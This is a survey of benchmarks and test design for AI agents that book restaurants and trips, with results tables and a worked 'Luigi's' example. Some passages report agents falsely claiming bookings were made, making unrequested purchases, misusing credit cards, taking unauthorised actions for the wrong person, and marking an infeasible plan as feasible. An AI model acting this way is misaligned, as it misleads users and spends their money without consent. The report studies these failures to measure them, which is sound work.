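The agent also needs to check whether a booking went through when the booking service's reply is unclear. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes a trip task in which the first booking returns a message that the operator has received the request but not yet confirmed it. In one version of the task, the ticket exists, and booking again leaves the user with two. In the other version, there is no ticket, and an agent that finishes without booking again leaves the user without the outbound journey. The reply is the same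 in both versions, so the agent has to look at the list of bookings, and the tester checks the log to see whether it did.

An agent can skip a check and still get the booking right. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an agent that cancelled the two flights a customer had named and reported the result without reading the database again. Both cancellations had gone through. The tester should record the skipped check as a risk and judge the booking by its end state.

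### The same errors in the newest agents

*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, November 2026), the broadest recent test of web agents, contains 300 tasks across 20 web applications. The applications run on the tester's own servers and return to the same starting data before every task. Twenty-six are travel tasks on two sites modelled on Google Flights and Airbnb. An agent has 50 browser actions per task and succeeds only if it meets every criterion for that task. Programs check the criteria against the sites' databases and the agent's actions where possible, and a judge model assesses the rest.

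The researchers tested twelve models. They ran most of them in GenericAgent, a basic browser harness, and the strongest in Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, three coding agents to which they added browser tools.

| Model | Harness | All tasks | Travel tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.1 Sol | Codex | 62.3% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 62.3% | 50.0% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | OpenCode | 60.7% | 53.8% |
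| Qwen 3.8 Max Prime | OpenCode | 55.7% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenCode | 48.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | GenericAgent | 30.3% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GenericAgent | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GenericAgent | 25.3% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GenericAgent | 23.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | GenericAgent | 22.3% | 30.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | GenericAgent | 15.7% | 23.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | GenericAgent | 13.0% | 15.4% |
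| Qwen 3.5 9B | GenericAgent | 5.0% | 3.8% |

These figures are lower than the same agents would score on ordinary errands, because the researchers excluded any task that a test agent solved at its first attempt. On a separate set of 100 easier tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro in GenericAgent succeeded 77% of the time. The travel column is also imprecise because it covers only 26 tasks, of which GPT 6.1 Sol completed 15 and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 13.

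Kerboua and colleagues describe several kinds of failure, and three of them would produce wrong bookings:

- **Wrong target.** Gemini 3.1 Pro had to email Leon Green at one address and used a different one. The message itself was fine.
- **Inexact constraint.** An agent filtered a product table by "Gadget" when the task said "Electronics". Others chose flights that did not meet the stated price, date or currency.
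- **Skipped verification.** Asked about one Warhammer video, an agent answered from another and never opened the right one.

The paper gives examples of these categories but does not count how often each occurs, so we can't tell which is most common. It does count the runs that used up their 50 actions, which made up 52% of GenericAgent's failures but only 14.5% of the programming agents' failures. The stronger agents usually stopped before the limit, and 59% of their failed runs had met some of the criteria. One of them, Kimi 3.1 Pro, did reach the limit in a run where it had prepared a sales order but left it marked "Not Saved".

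It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 29.3% to 48.0% when its harness changed from GenericAgent to OpenCode, so part of the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.5 may also come from the harness. The cleanest comparison is between Qwen 3.6 27B and Qwen 3.8 27B, which both ran in GenericAgent. The newer model scored 2.7 points higher overall and completed six travel tasks, compared with four for the older model.

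Results are better on simpler booking forms. In WebPageBench, published in September, Gemini 3.8 Flash with OpenManus completed 82% of all tasks. It passed all four tasks that mainly tested date selection and 26 of the 33 that mainly tested counters, such as the one for the number of guests. Four tasks are too few to show that one-day date errors no longer happen. Neither benchmark includes Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Gemini Tasks now uses.

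### Why the errors persist in capable models

The programming agents Codex and Claude Code failed more than a third of the tasks in WebArena-Pro, even though their models can complete software projects far more complicated than a restaurant reservation. There are four plausible explanations, and some have stronger evidence than others.

Some booking errors certainly happen because users leave part of what they want unsaid. "Washington", for example, is ambiguous. But unstated intent cannot account for most of the failures. GPT-5.4-nano continued with the wrong cities after the user had corrected it, and Operator chose 14 May when the request said 15 May. The tasks in WebArena-Pro also state what they require, and a second person checked that each was feasible.

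Another explanation is that booking has no equivalent of a failing software test. A programming agent can run the tests, see the expected value next to the actual one, and try again. A booking agent gets the same confirmation whether it booked the right Friday or the wrong one. The gap between declared and confirmed success in WebPageBench fits this explanation, as do the T1-Bench searches that returned "0 results" with no hint that the city was wrong. This evidence is indirect. A direct test would compare two copies of an agent, only one of which gets an automatic comparison of the reservation with the request, and none of these benchmarks ran one.

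Websites also differ from one another and change over time. There is good evidence that the interface matters, including GPT-5.4's failure on Doodle's grid and the large differences between harnesses. In WebArena-Pro, GPT 6.1 Sol completed 67% of tasks on a single site but 52% of tasks across several sites, which may be harder for other reasons too. The effect of change over time is still conjecture, and WebArena-Pro and WebPageBench cannot measure it because they keep their sites fixed.

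Assistants also fail in T1-Bench, where they don't use websites, so awkward websites cannot be the whole explanation either. Each model succeeded in all three attempts on at most one of the 25 food and dining tasks, which include restaurant reservations. This result somewhat overstates the problem, because a run passes only if it includes every function call in the reference solution with the same details and results. An assistant that made the right booking through different calls would fail. Winata and colleagues suggest that the low scores are due to the number of available functions, which is 15 for food and dining and at most 8 for any other single service.

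The last explanation is that training teaches agents to sound as if they have completed a booking. This could happen if a company trains an agent on the scores of a judge that reads only the conversation. Such a judge can reward the wrong behaviour, as it did when it gave GPT-5.4-nano a 5.0 for a flight the model never booked. But Winata and colleagues used the judge only to evaluate models, and there is no evidence here of how companies reward their booking agents, so this explanation is conjecture. Researchers could test it by training two copies of the same model, one rewarded for the judge's score and the other for the reservation in the database, and comparing how often each reports a booking that does not exist.

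## Writing test requests, including vague ones

A tester has to decide what a request means before judging whether an agent misread it. That is easy if the request gives the branch, date, time and party size, but people often leave some of these out or state them vaguely. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents 74 computer tasks in their original wording, and then again in the words of simulated people of different ages and backgrounds. The average share of requirements met fell from 69% to 44%. A test made up only of clear, complete requests would therefore overrate an agent.

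### A table at Luigi's

On Sunday 6 December 2026, a user asks for "a table for four next Friday around 7.30 at Luigi's". Luigi's has two branches, on Harbour Street and Mill Road.

"Next Friday" could be 11 or 18 December. For someone whose week starts on Monday, Sunday 6 December is the last day of the week, so next week's Friday is the 11th. Someone whose week starts on Sunday may call the 11th "this Friday" and the 18th "next Friday". "Around 7.30" presumably means the evening, but the user hasn't said how much earlier or later would do. If Luigi's takes bookings every quarter of an hour and the tester allows 15 minutes either way, 12 bookings fit the request (three times, two dates and two branches).

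If the test accepts all 12, an agent can pick the wrong branch without asking and still pass. If it accepts only one branch and date, and the agent can't find out which, the agent can pass only by luck. The solution is to decide what this user wants, hide it from the agent, and have a simulated user (a model or script that plays the customer) reveal it when asked.

Suppose the user wants a table for four at Mill Road on 11 December and would take any time from 19:15 to 19:45. The acceptable set is every booking that would satisfy the request, which here means a table at 19:15, 19:30 or 19:45. The agent should book only one. The tester may also decide that only 19:30 counts when it is free, since the agent then has no reason to choose another time. If none of the three times is available, the set is empty and the agent should not book.

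The tester must also decide which gaps the agent may fill without asking. Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *iPrefBench*, sort every missing detail into one of two groups: the agent can infer it from the user's past activity, or only the user can supply it. In "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past reservations identify the restaurant, but the agent has to ask for the time and party size. The same sorting works for Luigi's:

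| Words in the request | Possible meanings | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| "for four" | Four people, including the user | Use it as stated |
| "next Friday" | 11 or 18 December | Ask, unless the user's calendar settles it |
| "around 7.30" | 19:15, 19:30 or 19:45 | Choose the free time nearest to 19:30 |
| "at Luigi's" | Harbour Street or Mill Road | Ask, unless past bookings clearly favour one branch |

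These labels hold only for the context the agent receives. If the agent's input includes a calendar entry for dinner at Luigi's on 11 December, it doesn't need to ask about the date. If past bookings are split evenly between the branches, it still has to ask which one. When Ning and colleagues' reviewers found weak or mixed evidence for a detail the agent was supposed to infer, they changed the user's history until it supported a clear answer. A tester can also show the request and its context to several people who have not seen any agent's results. If they disagree about a detail, the agent should have to ask about it.

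A lucky guess can still produce the right booking. Ning and colleagues made this less likely by choosing, where possible, hidden values that differed from the app's defaults. For Luigi's, the tester can write four versions of the test, one for each combination of date and branch, all with the same opening request. An agent that always guesses 11 December at Harbour Street will get one of the four right, while one that asks can get them all right.

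### Four kinds of request

Vague requests alone are not enough, because an agent could do well on them by asking about everything. An evaluation needs at least four kinds:

| Kind | Example | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | "Luigi's on Mill Road, Friday 11 December, 7.30 p.m., four people" | That booking, with no questions about those details |
| Ambiguous | "A table for four next Friday around 7.30 at Luigi's" | A question about the date and branch, then a booking from the acceptable set |
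| Impossible as stated | "Luigi's on Mill Road, Friday 12 December, 7.30 p.m., four people" | No booking until the user has resolved the contradiction |
| Changed midway | A request for four people, followed by "Sorry, make it six" | One table for six and no leftover table for four |

The weekday and date in the impossible request don't match, because 12 December 2026 is a Saturday. The agent shouldn't decide for itself which one the user got wrong. A request can also be impossible because the party is larger than the restaurant accepts.

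For a changed request, the tester has to decide when the change arrives. If it arrives before the agent books, the agent only has to use the new details. If it arrives afterwards, the agent has to update the reservation, or cancel it and make another. An agent that books again without cancelling leaves the user with two tables. Changed requests cover changes in what the user wants. If someone else takes a table during the run, that is a change in the test environment.

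### Scoring questions and substitutions

Testers first need a rule for what counts as a question. *AM-Bench* (2026) counts any explicit request to the user for information, constraints, approval or permission that the task needs, even if the user never answers. It does not count doubts in the model's private reasoning or optional offers unrelated to the task. By this rule, "I'll book Mill Road on the 11th, is that right?" counts as a question if the agent sends it to the user.

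**A needless question** wastes the user's time but does not make the booking wrong. The tester should count it separately from booking errors and have the simulated user answer it so the run can continue. Extra questions may also make the agent perform worse. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that in software tasks, performance often levelled off or declined as agents asked more questions, partly because the answers added irrelevant information.

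Tests should record **necessary questions the agent didn't ask**, even when the booking is right. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed 78 successful runs by four agents on tasks meant to require clarification. In 69 of them, the agent picked the right item while at least two readings of the request were still open. In only three did the agent succeed after the user gave an answer that resolved the ambiguity.

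It also helps to distinguish an agent that overlooks a gap in the request from one that fills it openly. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, sorts responses into those that ask, those that state an assumption and go ahead, and those that show no sign of noticing the gap. If an agent books the 11th and adds "I assumed you meant this coming Friday", the user can still correct it. The agent should have asked first, but its message is more useful than a confirmation alone.

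An unannounced substitution fails when the booking is outside the acceptable set. If the Mill Road branch is full and the agent books Harbour Street without asking, the booking is wrong even if the agent mentions the change afterwards. Hiding the change is worse because the user may go to the wrong branch. If the user agrees to Harbour Street first, that booking joins the acceptable set. The simulated user's instructions should therefore list which alternatives to accept, or the model playing the user may agree to whatever the agent suggests.

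Ning and colleagues score an agent's questions on recall and precision. Recall is the share of details available only from the user that the agent asked for. Precision is the share of its questions that asked for a new detail of this kind. Suppose the Luigi's agent needs to know which branch and which Friday the user wants, but asks only about the branch and whether anyone has a birthday. Recall is 50% because it asked for one of the two details it needed, and precision is 50% because one of its two questions asked for such a detail.

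Tests need fully specified requests as well as vague ones, because how often an agent asks questions about vague requests doesn't show how well it judges when a question is needed. *CLEAT* (2026) compared methods for getting agents to ask and found that methods with similar question rates could differ substantially in how well the agents made that judgment.

The log should also record when the agent asks each question, because asking which Friday the user meant is of little use after the agent has committed to a booking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that in simulated office work, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked their first question on average 43% and 50% of the way through the run, respectively, counting only runs in which they asked one.

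### How often agents ask

Current agents ask users too few questions. Ning and colleagues, from Apple and Ohio State University, tested seven models on 130 incomplete requests in a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. Each model received the user's activity history and could ask the simulated user a question at any point.

| Model | Whole task correct | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
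| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

Claude Opus 5 completed 91.6% of the required operations, such as making a reservation, but often with the wrong details, so operating the apps was not the main difficulty. Sometimes a model noticed that a detail was missing and guessed. Qwen 3.8-27B, for example, often considered asking in its reasoning, then decided to guess. In other runs, the model never treated the detail as a choice. One agent, asked to book a round trip but given no dates, accepted the dates that the app had already filled in. Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when they hit a visible obstacle because the user's preferred option was unavailable.

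Telling an agent to look for gaps before it starts also helps. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 5's recall rose from 26% to 85% and its success rate from 39% to 54%. But it asked 1.37 times per task instead of 0.24, and precision fell from 60% to 43%, so more than half of its questions were unnecessary.

In Li and colleagues' study, however, GPT-6 Astra succeeded less often when simulated people reworded the tasks, and requiring it to ask a question was not enough to recover the loss. Only 24% of the 609 questions the nine agents asked were about a requirement the user had left out. The results may differ because Ning and colleagues deliberately removed details that the user could supply. In 60% of Li and colleagues' cases that lost points, the agent acted on something the user had said but got it wrong, and asking about missing details would not fix that.

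### Gaia2's ambiguity tasks

*Gaia2*, a benchmark from Meta (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), simulates a phone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a cab service. One part contains 160 tasks that are impossible, contradictory or open to several valid answers. In one task, the user asks for an hour of yoga at 6 p.m. every day from 16 to 21 October 2024 and wants to be told about any conflicts.

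The agent should carry out the clear steps and then report the problem. The task ends there because the user never replies. A program compares every change the agent made with a reference list, and a judge model assesses free text such as the final message. This kind of test does not need a simulated user, but it cannot show whether the agent would use the user's answer correctly. A longer test would be needed to catch GPT-5.4-nano's mistake, where it kept searching for flights from Washington State after the user corrected it.

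Gaia2 also required its task writers to tell the agent clearly to report ambiguities, because users differ in how often they want to hear about them. The Luigi's request contains no such instruction. Gaia2 therefore measures whether an agent can spot an ambiguity when told to look for one, and its scores may overstate how often the agent would ask unprompted.

GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the best score on the ambiguity tasks in the original study, at 51.9%. It scored 69.2% on tasks that required a series of clear actions and 79.6% on searches. With minimal reasoning, it scored 20.6% on the ambiguity tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking scored 27.3% on them, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.7%.

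These are old models, and the newest entries on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* date from September 2025. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, August 2026) reported results for newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on four of Gaia2's seven kinds of task, in English and ten other languages. Ambiguity was still the hardest of the four in every language.

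### Trips with linked constraints

A request can be clear and still hard to satisfy because its parts depend on one another. *CRAB-Bench*, from Carnegie Mellon University, automatically generates such requests, each for a trip with an outbound flight, a return flight, a hotel and an attraction. In one example, the user wants to leave Chicago for Pittsburgh between 20 and 25 June and stay three nights. The flights must be in the morning, the hotel must have at least three stars, and the budget is $1,200.

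The generator builds each task as follows:

1. It attaches each condition to the items it concerns. "Morning" applies to a single flight, while the budget links the flights and the hotel.
2. A solver finds at least one valid trip. It settles the linked properties, such as dates and prices, before choosing the rest of each item.
3. The generator adds near misses that break one condition, such as an afternoon flight that is otherwise right.
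4. It adds items that look suitable alone but fit no complete trip. With a $700 budget and every flight at $350, for example, a hotel at $400 a night can never work.
5. It loads all the items into the booking database.

The benchmark has 200 tasks, 50 each with one, two, three or four starting trips. In the hardest group, a single valid trip is hidden among about 2,000 misleading items. Tasks with four starting trips have an average of 53 valid trips, because parts of the starting trips can be recombined. A program therefore checks the final bookings against the conditions instead of comparing them with one stored answer. Test designers could similarly fill Luigi's diary with near misses, such as the right time at the wrong branch or a table for two on the right evening.

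Flexible dates made the tasks harder. When the user could leave on any day in a five-day window, the four agents' success rates ranged from 8% to 33%, compared with 27% to 62% when the day was fixed. The flexible requests had more than twice as many linked conditions on average. Adding "any evening next week" to a restaurant request may not make the job easier.

CRAB-Bench also varies the user. Its simulator, RUSE, covers how users talk, disclose information, express uncertainty and react to errors. It takes these four aspects of behaviour from an earlier study by Zhou and colleagues that compared people with 31 model-played users. RUSE instructs the model playing the user to keep replies short, give most details only when asked, and correct mistakes without helping the agent recover. There are three personas: terse, neutral and impatient.

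All four agents did worse with RUSE than with an ordinary, more cooperative simulator:

| Agent | Ordinary simulator | RUSE | Bookings correct with RUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75% | 61% | 73% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 44% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 32% | 62% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 45% | 20% | 28% |

With RUSE, every agent's success rate is lower than its share of correct bookings, because a successful run must also pass checks on the conversation. For instance, the agent must name the hotel before booking it, and the price it quotes must match the charge. Scores on these checks hardly changed with RUSE, so most of the drop in success rates came from wrong or missing bookings. DeepSeek, Anthropic and Alibaba have since released newer models.

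The researchers call gradual disclosure the most damaging behaviour, but they report that the short, blunt style alone cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 48% to 20%. Impatient users did not lower success rates, perhaps because they said plainly when something was wrong. With terse users, GLM-5 made and then cancelled about twice as many bookings.

The breakdown of failures covers the final bookings and the conversation separately:

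| Check | Failures | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Final bookings | 356 | Could not handle payment, 37%; user gave up early, 25%; wrong items booked, 23%; trip only partly booked, 6% |
| Agreement between words and actions | 280 | Name not given before booking, 56%; wrong total in the summary, 16%; booking differed from the approved plan, 12%; wrong booking ID, 11%; wrong price, 4% |
| Proper ending | 102 | No offer to transfer an incomplete booking to a human, 96% |

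The 96% figure should be interpreted carefully. The paper's discussion describes these runs as leaving incorrect bookings uncancelled without telling the user, but the rule that the agents broke concerns trips that were only partly booked. In both cases, the user is left with reservations that don't make up the requested trip. A restaurant test should check for the same problem after a failed change, such as a table for four that is still booked after the user has asked for six.

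### Simulated users and real customers

The main objection to these tests is that a model playing a customer doesn't behave like a real one. CRAB-Bench cites work by Seshadri and colleagues, who found that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. Because the error changes direction, a tester can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to the scores. Zhou and colleagues also found that a more capable model doesn't necessarily imitate people more faithfully.

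CRAB-Bench argues that RUSE is closer to real users because it follows behaviour observed in people and includes several personas. It acknowledges that RUSE is still a language model with the known faults of such simulators, and that it does not cover deception or wandering off topic. This answer is reasonable but incomplete. The drop in scores shows that agents are sensitive to the user's manner, but researchers would have to give real people the same tasks to show that RUSE predicts success with customers.

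It is easier to check whether a simulated user follows its instructions. Ning and colleagues read their simulated user's answers to four agents and found that 96.6% were consistent with the hidden facts and answered only what the agent had asked. This is good evidence that the simulator followed its instructions, though it doesn't show that real users would answer so precisely.

A simulated user can also ask for something that the scoring program counts as a failure. In 11% of the cases where Li and colleagues' agents lost points, the agent had stopped because the user asked it to, but the scoring program still required the finished action. In one case, an older user wanted to agree a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer. The agent stopped before sending it, and the user rated the agent five out of five, while the scoring program recorded a failure. Testers should therefore check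 a sample of failed runs for such conflicts, including runs where the simulated user gave up. Having a few real people make the Luigi's request can also show whether people answer questions in ways the script left out.

### Several people booking together

Restaurant bookings often involve a group, and the party size may change while people are talking. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen et al., 2026) tests voice agents that serve several simulated people at once. Each person has a private goal and certain permissions, and can interrupt or object. The benchmark has 100 scenarios, each in eight versions that vary group size, speech clarity and the amount of follow-up. In one restaurant scenario, the agent must replace an outdated party size with the final count.

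A session succeeds only if the agent handles everyone's request correctly, protects private information and leaves the right end state. Four agents did the tasks that required changes to a booking system or other software:

| Agent | Sessions successful | Successful without unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 65.4% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 65.0% | 46.8% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 57.6% | 46.6% |
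| Seeduplex 3.0 | 50.0% | 26.0% |

An action is unauthorised if the agent takes it in the wrong person's name or if it exceeds what the speaker is allowed to do. On spoken tasks without software, the best of 13 agents succeeded 62% of the time, and no open-weight model reached 20%. When tasks involved four to seven people instead of two or three, the success rates of the four agents in the table fell by 20% to 29% in relative terms. These results cover 20 subject areas, and Lin and colleagues do not give a separate score for party-size changes.

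In one restaurant session, Cameron, the server, asked Gemini 3.8 Live to read back the party size. It correctly answered four, the number in the reservation, although five people were speaking. But it had mistaken Cameron for Avery, one of the diners, so it looked up the reservation in Avery's name. It also never recorded that another diner, Blake, was paying only for an entrée and tea, so the session failed.

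To test party size, the tester can have Ana ask for a table for four, Ben add a guest, and Ana then say that the guest has cancelled. The final count is four, but an agent that only adds each new name will book for five. Lin and colleagues accept an agent that acts on the first valid request and revises it, or one that waits until the group has settled. The tester should also include someone who talks about the dinner but is not going.

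## Building a test environment where bookings can change or fail

Every test needs something for the agent to book with, such as a website, a booking service or a person who answers the phone. The choice limits which errors a tester can find. On a site where tables never sell out, for example, a tester can't learn what the agent does when a slot disappears.

| Setting | What it measures well | What it hides | Main costs |
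|---|---|---|---|
| Live website | Whether the agent can use the site today, including its logins and bot checks | Everything after the last click, if the test stops there, and rare faults that the tester can't trigger | Held tables, fees, suspended accounts, requests that expire |
| Replica website | Use of date pickers, menus and forms under identical conditions | Blocks, logins and the untidiness of real sites | Building the copy and keeping it up to date |
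| Simulated booking tools | Choices, changes of plan and faults in the booking service | Anything to do with web pages | Making the tools behave like a real service |
| Phone call | Conversation, including counter-offers and misunderstandings | The restaurant's diary, unless the tester can read it | A host's time, or the work of simulating a host |

### Live websites

Only a live site can show whether an agent can book there today, but the results are hard to repeat. *WebArena* (2023), an early benchmark built on copies of websites, avoided live sites because their content and settings change and because they use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out software. *WebChoreArena* (2025) also avoided them, because product listings and review counts change too often for a stored answer to stay correct. If one agent tries to book a table on Monday and another tries on Thursday, the second may do worse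 only because no tables are left.

The tester usually can't read a live site's records either. According to *WAREX* (2025), this is why WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, relies on a judge model.

Some sites also block agents. According to Faisal, Resy banned bots after agents swarmed its restaurants. Resy's own account is narrower: in a post about reservation fraud, it says it blocks bot traffic, cancels suspicious reservations and deactivates rogue accounts, among other measures. But Resy has announced that people can book its US restaurants inside ChatGPT. An agent with an approved connection can therefore use Resy, while one that clicks through the website may get its user's account deactivated.

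Travel sites have similar restrictions. *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (Neely, The Verge, 2026) summarises reports that Delta is stopping agents from booking tickets and that users have run into new blocks at Amtrak. Some agents also trigger defences that sites built against fraud and data harvesting.

A tester should report blocked runs separately but keep them in the total, because a user whose agent is blocked doesn't get a table. If an agent makes 100 attempts, the site blocks 20, and 60 end in a correct booking, the agent succeeds in 60% of all attempts and 75% of those the site allowed.

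Test requests for live sites also expire, since nobody can book a table for Friday 11 December 2026 once that day has passed. The tester can store the request as a rule, such as "the Friday after next Monday", and have a program work out the date and the correct answer before each run. The task still changes a little, because the new Friday may be a holiday or fall on another page of the calendar. A replica avoids this by keeping its clock fixed, but the tester must then give the agent the same date so that "tomorrow" means the same day to the agent as it does on the site.

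Most live tests should stop before payment, or before the final button if there is nothing to pay, so that restaurants don't hold tables nobody intends to use. But these tests leave out the last two stages of a booking, committing and reporting back, so they can't reveal a duplicate reservation or a false report of success.

The tester should remove saved cards from the account, because an instruction to stop isn't enough protection. Operator bought eggs without being asked to, and Kapoor et al. (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found from agents' logs that some had misused credit cards in flight-booking tasks. To test the final stages on a live site, the tester needs restaurants that have agreed to take the bookings, show what they received and release the tables.

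### Replica sites

*REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025) provides copies of 11 websites. One is OpenDining, a copy of OpenTable where an agent can search for tables by time and party size and make or manage reservations. Others are modeled on Airbnb, Uber and United Airlines. The benchmark has 112 tasks, a few of them deliberately impossible, such as booking a flight that doesn't exist.

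Each site starts every run with the same date, prices and availability, and with the user already logged in. The site saves the agent's changes in the browser's storage, and a program compares that storage before and after the run. The tester can also make any of the sites respond slowly or hide the labels that help software read a page, and can make the Uber copy fail while finding a driver or booking the ride.

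Replicas leave out some of the difficulties of real sites. Garg and colleagues removed CAPTCHAs and bot detection, so a good score shows that an agent can operate the form but not that it could get past those checks on the real site. The replicas use buttons and menus from one design library, whereas real restaurants' date pickers vary widely. Availability is also fixed, so no other diner can take a table while the agent is choosing.

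*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) rates REAL as realistic and well isolated from the outside world, but finds that no automated check confirms its tasks are feasible and that each task exists in only one version. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) creates the data for its ten replica sites from a seed, a number that determines every profile, listing and message. A tester can reuse the seed to recreate a run exactly or change it to get new data. *OpenApps* (2025) varies its simulated apps to measure how reliably agents operate them.

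In the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking did best on REAL, completing 41% of the tasks. A later collection of results, Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL*, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 first at 74.7% and GPT-5 at 61.8%. It also lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking twice, at 71.8% and 41.1%. Both entries are for the same model, so the harness or the choice of tasks must account for much of the rise in scores. Some entries lack results for some tasks.

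These scores are weak evidence about restaurant booking in late 2026, because the collection's newest models are from 2025 and it has no separate score for OpenDining. AGI, Inc.'s *What is REAL Bench?* reports 99.8% for the company's own agent on 1,000 shopping tasks on a REAL replica, which suggests that agents can nearly master a replica that doesn't change. A tester who uses OpenDining should check some of its automatic scores by hand, because *WAREX* describes REAL's judge model as more accurate than the program that inspects browser storage.

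### Simulated tools and phone calls

A simulated booking tool replaces the web page with a program that answers the agent's requests and updates a database, as in T1-Bench and CRAB-Bench. Such tools are cheap to run and easy to reset, and testers can make them fail on purpose. But testers can't use them to check whether an agent would click the wrong day in a calendar.

A real phone call is the only full test of a phone agent, but it uses a host's time. British restaurants already struggle to manage automated requests, according to Business Quarter. A hundred three-minute test calls would take five hours. The tester would also need to see the restaurant's booking diary afterwards.

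A cheaper option is to hire people to play the host, with a script and a diary that the tester can read. A model could also play the host. *Agentic Persona Control and Task State Tracking for Realistic User Simulation* (2026) uses the reverse setup, in which simulated guests place orders with an AI system that acts for the restaurant. It combines 20 guest personalities with three orders each to make 60 test conversations. A booking test would need simulated hosts who offer 19:30 when the agent asks for 19:00, or say that only the terrace is free. To test for mishearing, it would also need speech and background noise.

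Most testers will need more than one test environment. They can run the repeated tests on replicas and simulated tools, then make a small number of live bookings, with the restaurants' consent, to check whether the results hold for real bookings.

### Changes while the agent is working

In a test environment that never changes, an agent that rechecks its plan before booking gets the same score as one that doesn't. *LiveGeo* compares agents in fixed and changing conditions. It simulates six cities using real map data, with 1,376 places and 31 tools for tasks such as finding restaurants, planning routes and reading messages. Of its 1,237 tasks, 1,088 are static. The other 149 repeat static tasks with the same request and starting conditions, but something relevant changes during the task, such as a restaurant closing.

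The simulation has its own clock. An agent can look things up, submit an interim plan and move the clock forward. A program then applies the events scheduled for that period, which are the same for every agent. The agent has to look for the changes, and its final plan must fit the new conditions.

The researchers ran the 149 tasks without changes, with only the relevant changes, and with unrelated events added:

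| Model | No changes | Relevant changes | Relevant and unrelated changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.2% | 14.1% | 13.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.8% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21.5% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.5% | 6.0% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision | 18.1% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | 14.8% | 10.1% | 6.7% |
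| Kimi K3 | 6.0% | 2.7% | 2.0% |

The average success rate fell from 19.1% when nothing changed to 5.7% with relevant changes, and to 4.0% when unrelated events were added. A static test would not have shown how differently Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 handle changes. Their success rates were close when nothing changed, but Gemini succeeded about five times as often once relevant changes occurred.

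Agents mostly failed to check again for changes. They made between 72% and 95% of their lookups in the first third of the available time, and after a relevant change, only about a fifth of runs checked the place or condition it affected. When three of the models were given every necessary update directly, their average success rate was 16.3%, compared with 7.2% when they had to find the updates themselves and 21.9% when nothing changed. Failure to find the changes therefore accounted for more than half of the drop in success.

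Agents also had difficulty using the new information. Even in runs where the agent saw every relevant change, it made the right final decision only 43% of the time. In one of these failures, Claude Opus 5 correctly calculated that a traffic jam had made a trip too long, wrote that it could not be done in time, and still marked it as feasible.

LiveGeo's percentages don't measure how often restaurant bookings go wrong, because every changing task includes an event that alters the correct answer, whereas most restaurants stay open after someone books. Some failures also involve details that a diner wouldn't need. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right venue for one meeting but failed because it gave the map coordinates as (0, 0).

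### Two attempts to arrange a dinner

Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each had to arrange a one-hour dinner in London for eight people with low budgets. Everyone was free from 18:34 to 20:30, and one guest, Priya, needed vegetarian food. At 11:22 on the simulated clock, a restaurant called The Buttery closed for a private function. At 11:38, Priya dropped the vegetarian requirement. That made Bill's, which had no vegetarian food, the correct choice.

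Claude Opus 5 looked up The Buttery at 11:14 and found that it was cheap, had vegetarian food and could seat eight. Opus submitted it as an interim plan, moved the clock to 12:30 and immediately submitted it again as the final answer. The model missed both changes and still rejected Bill's for lacking vegetarian food. It had used only 13 of its 200 permitted steps, so it could have checked again.

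Another flaw in the environment appeared when Opus checked for free tables at The Buttery. The tool returned an empty list, which would normally mean that the restaurant was full, but a technical label showed that the data was missing. A test tool should return clearly different answers for "no free tables" and "no information", so that the tester can tell whether an agent ignored a full restaurant.

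Grok 4.5 first booked The Buttery, then moved the clock to 11:45 and looked again, found the closure notice and searched for a replacement. It missed Priya's change of mind, so it also ruled out Bill's and chose Flat Iron. The booking tool accepted eight people there, although the listed maximum was seven. Two later lookups showed the same maximum.

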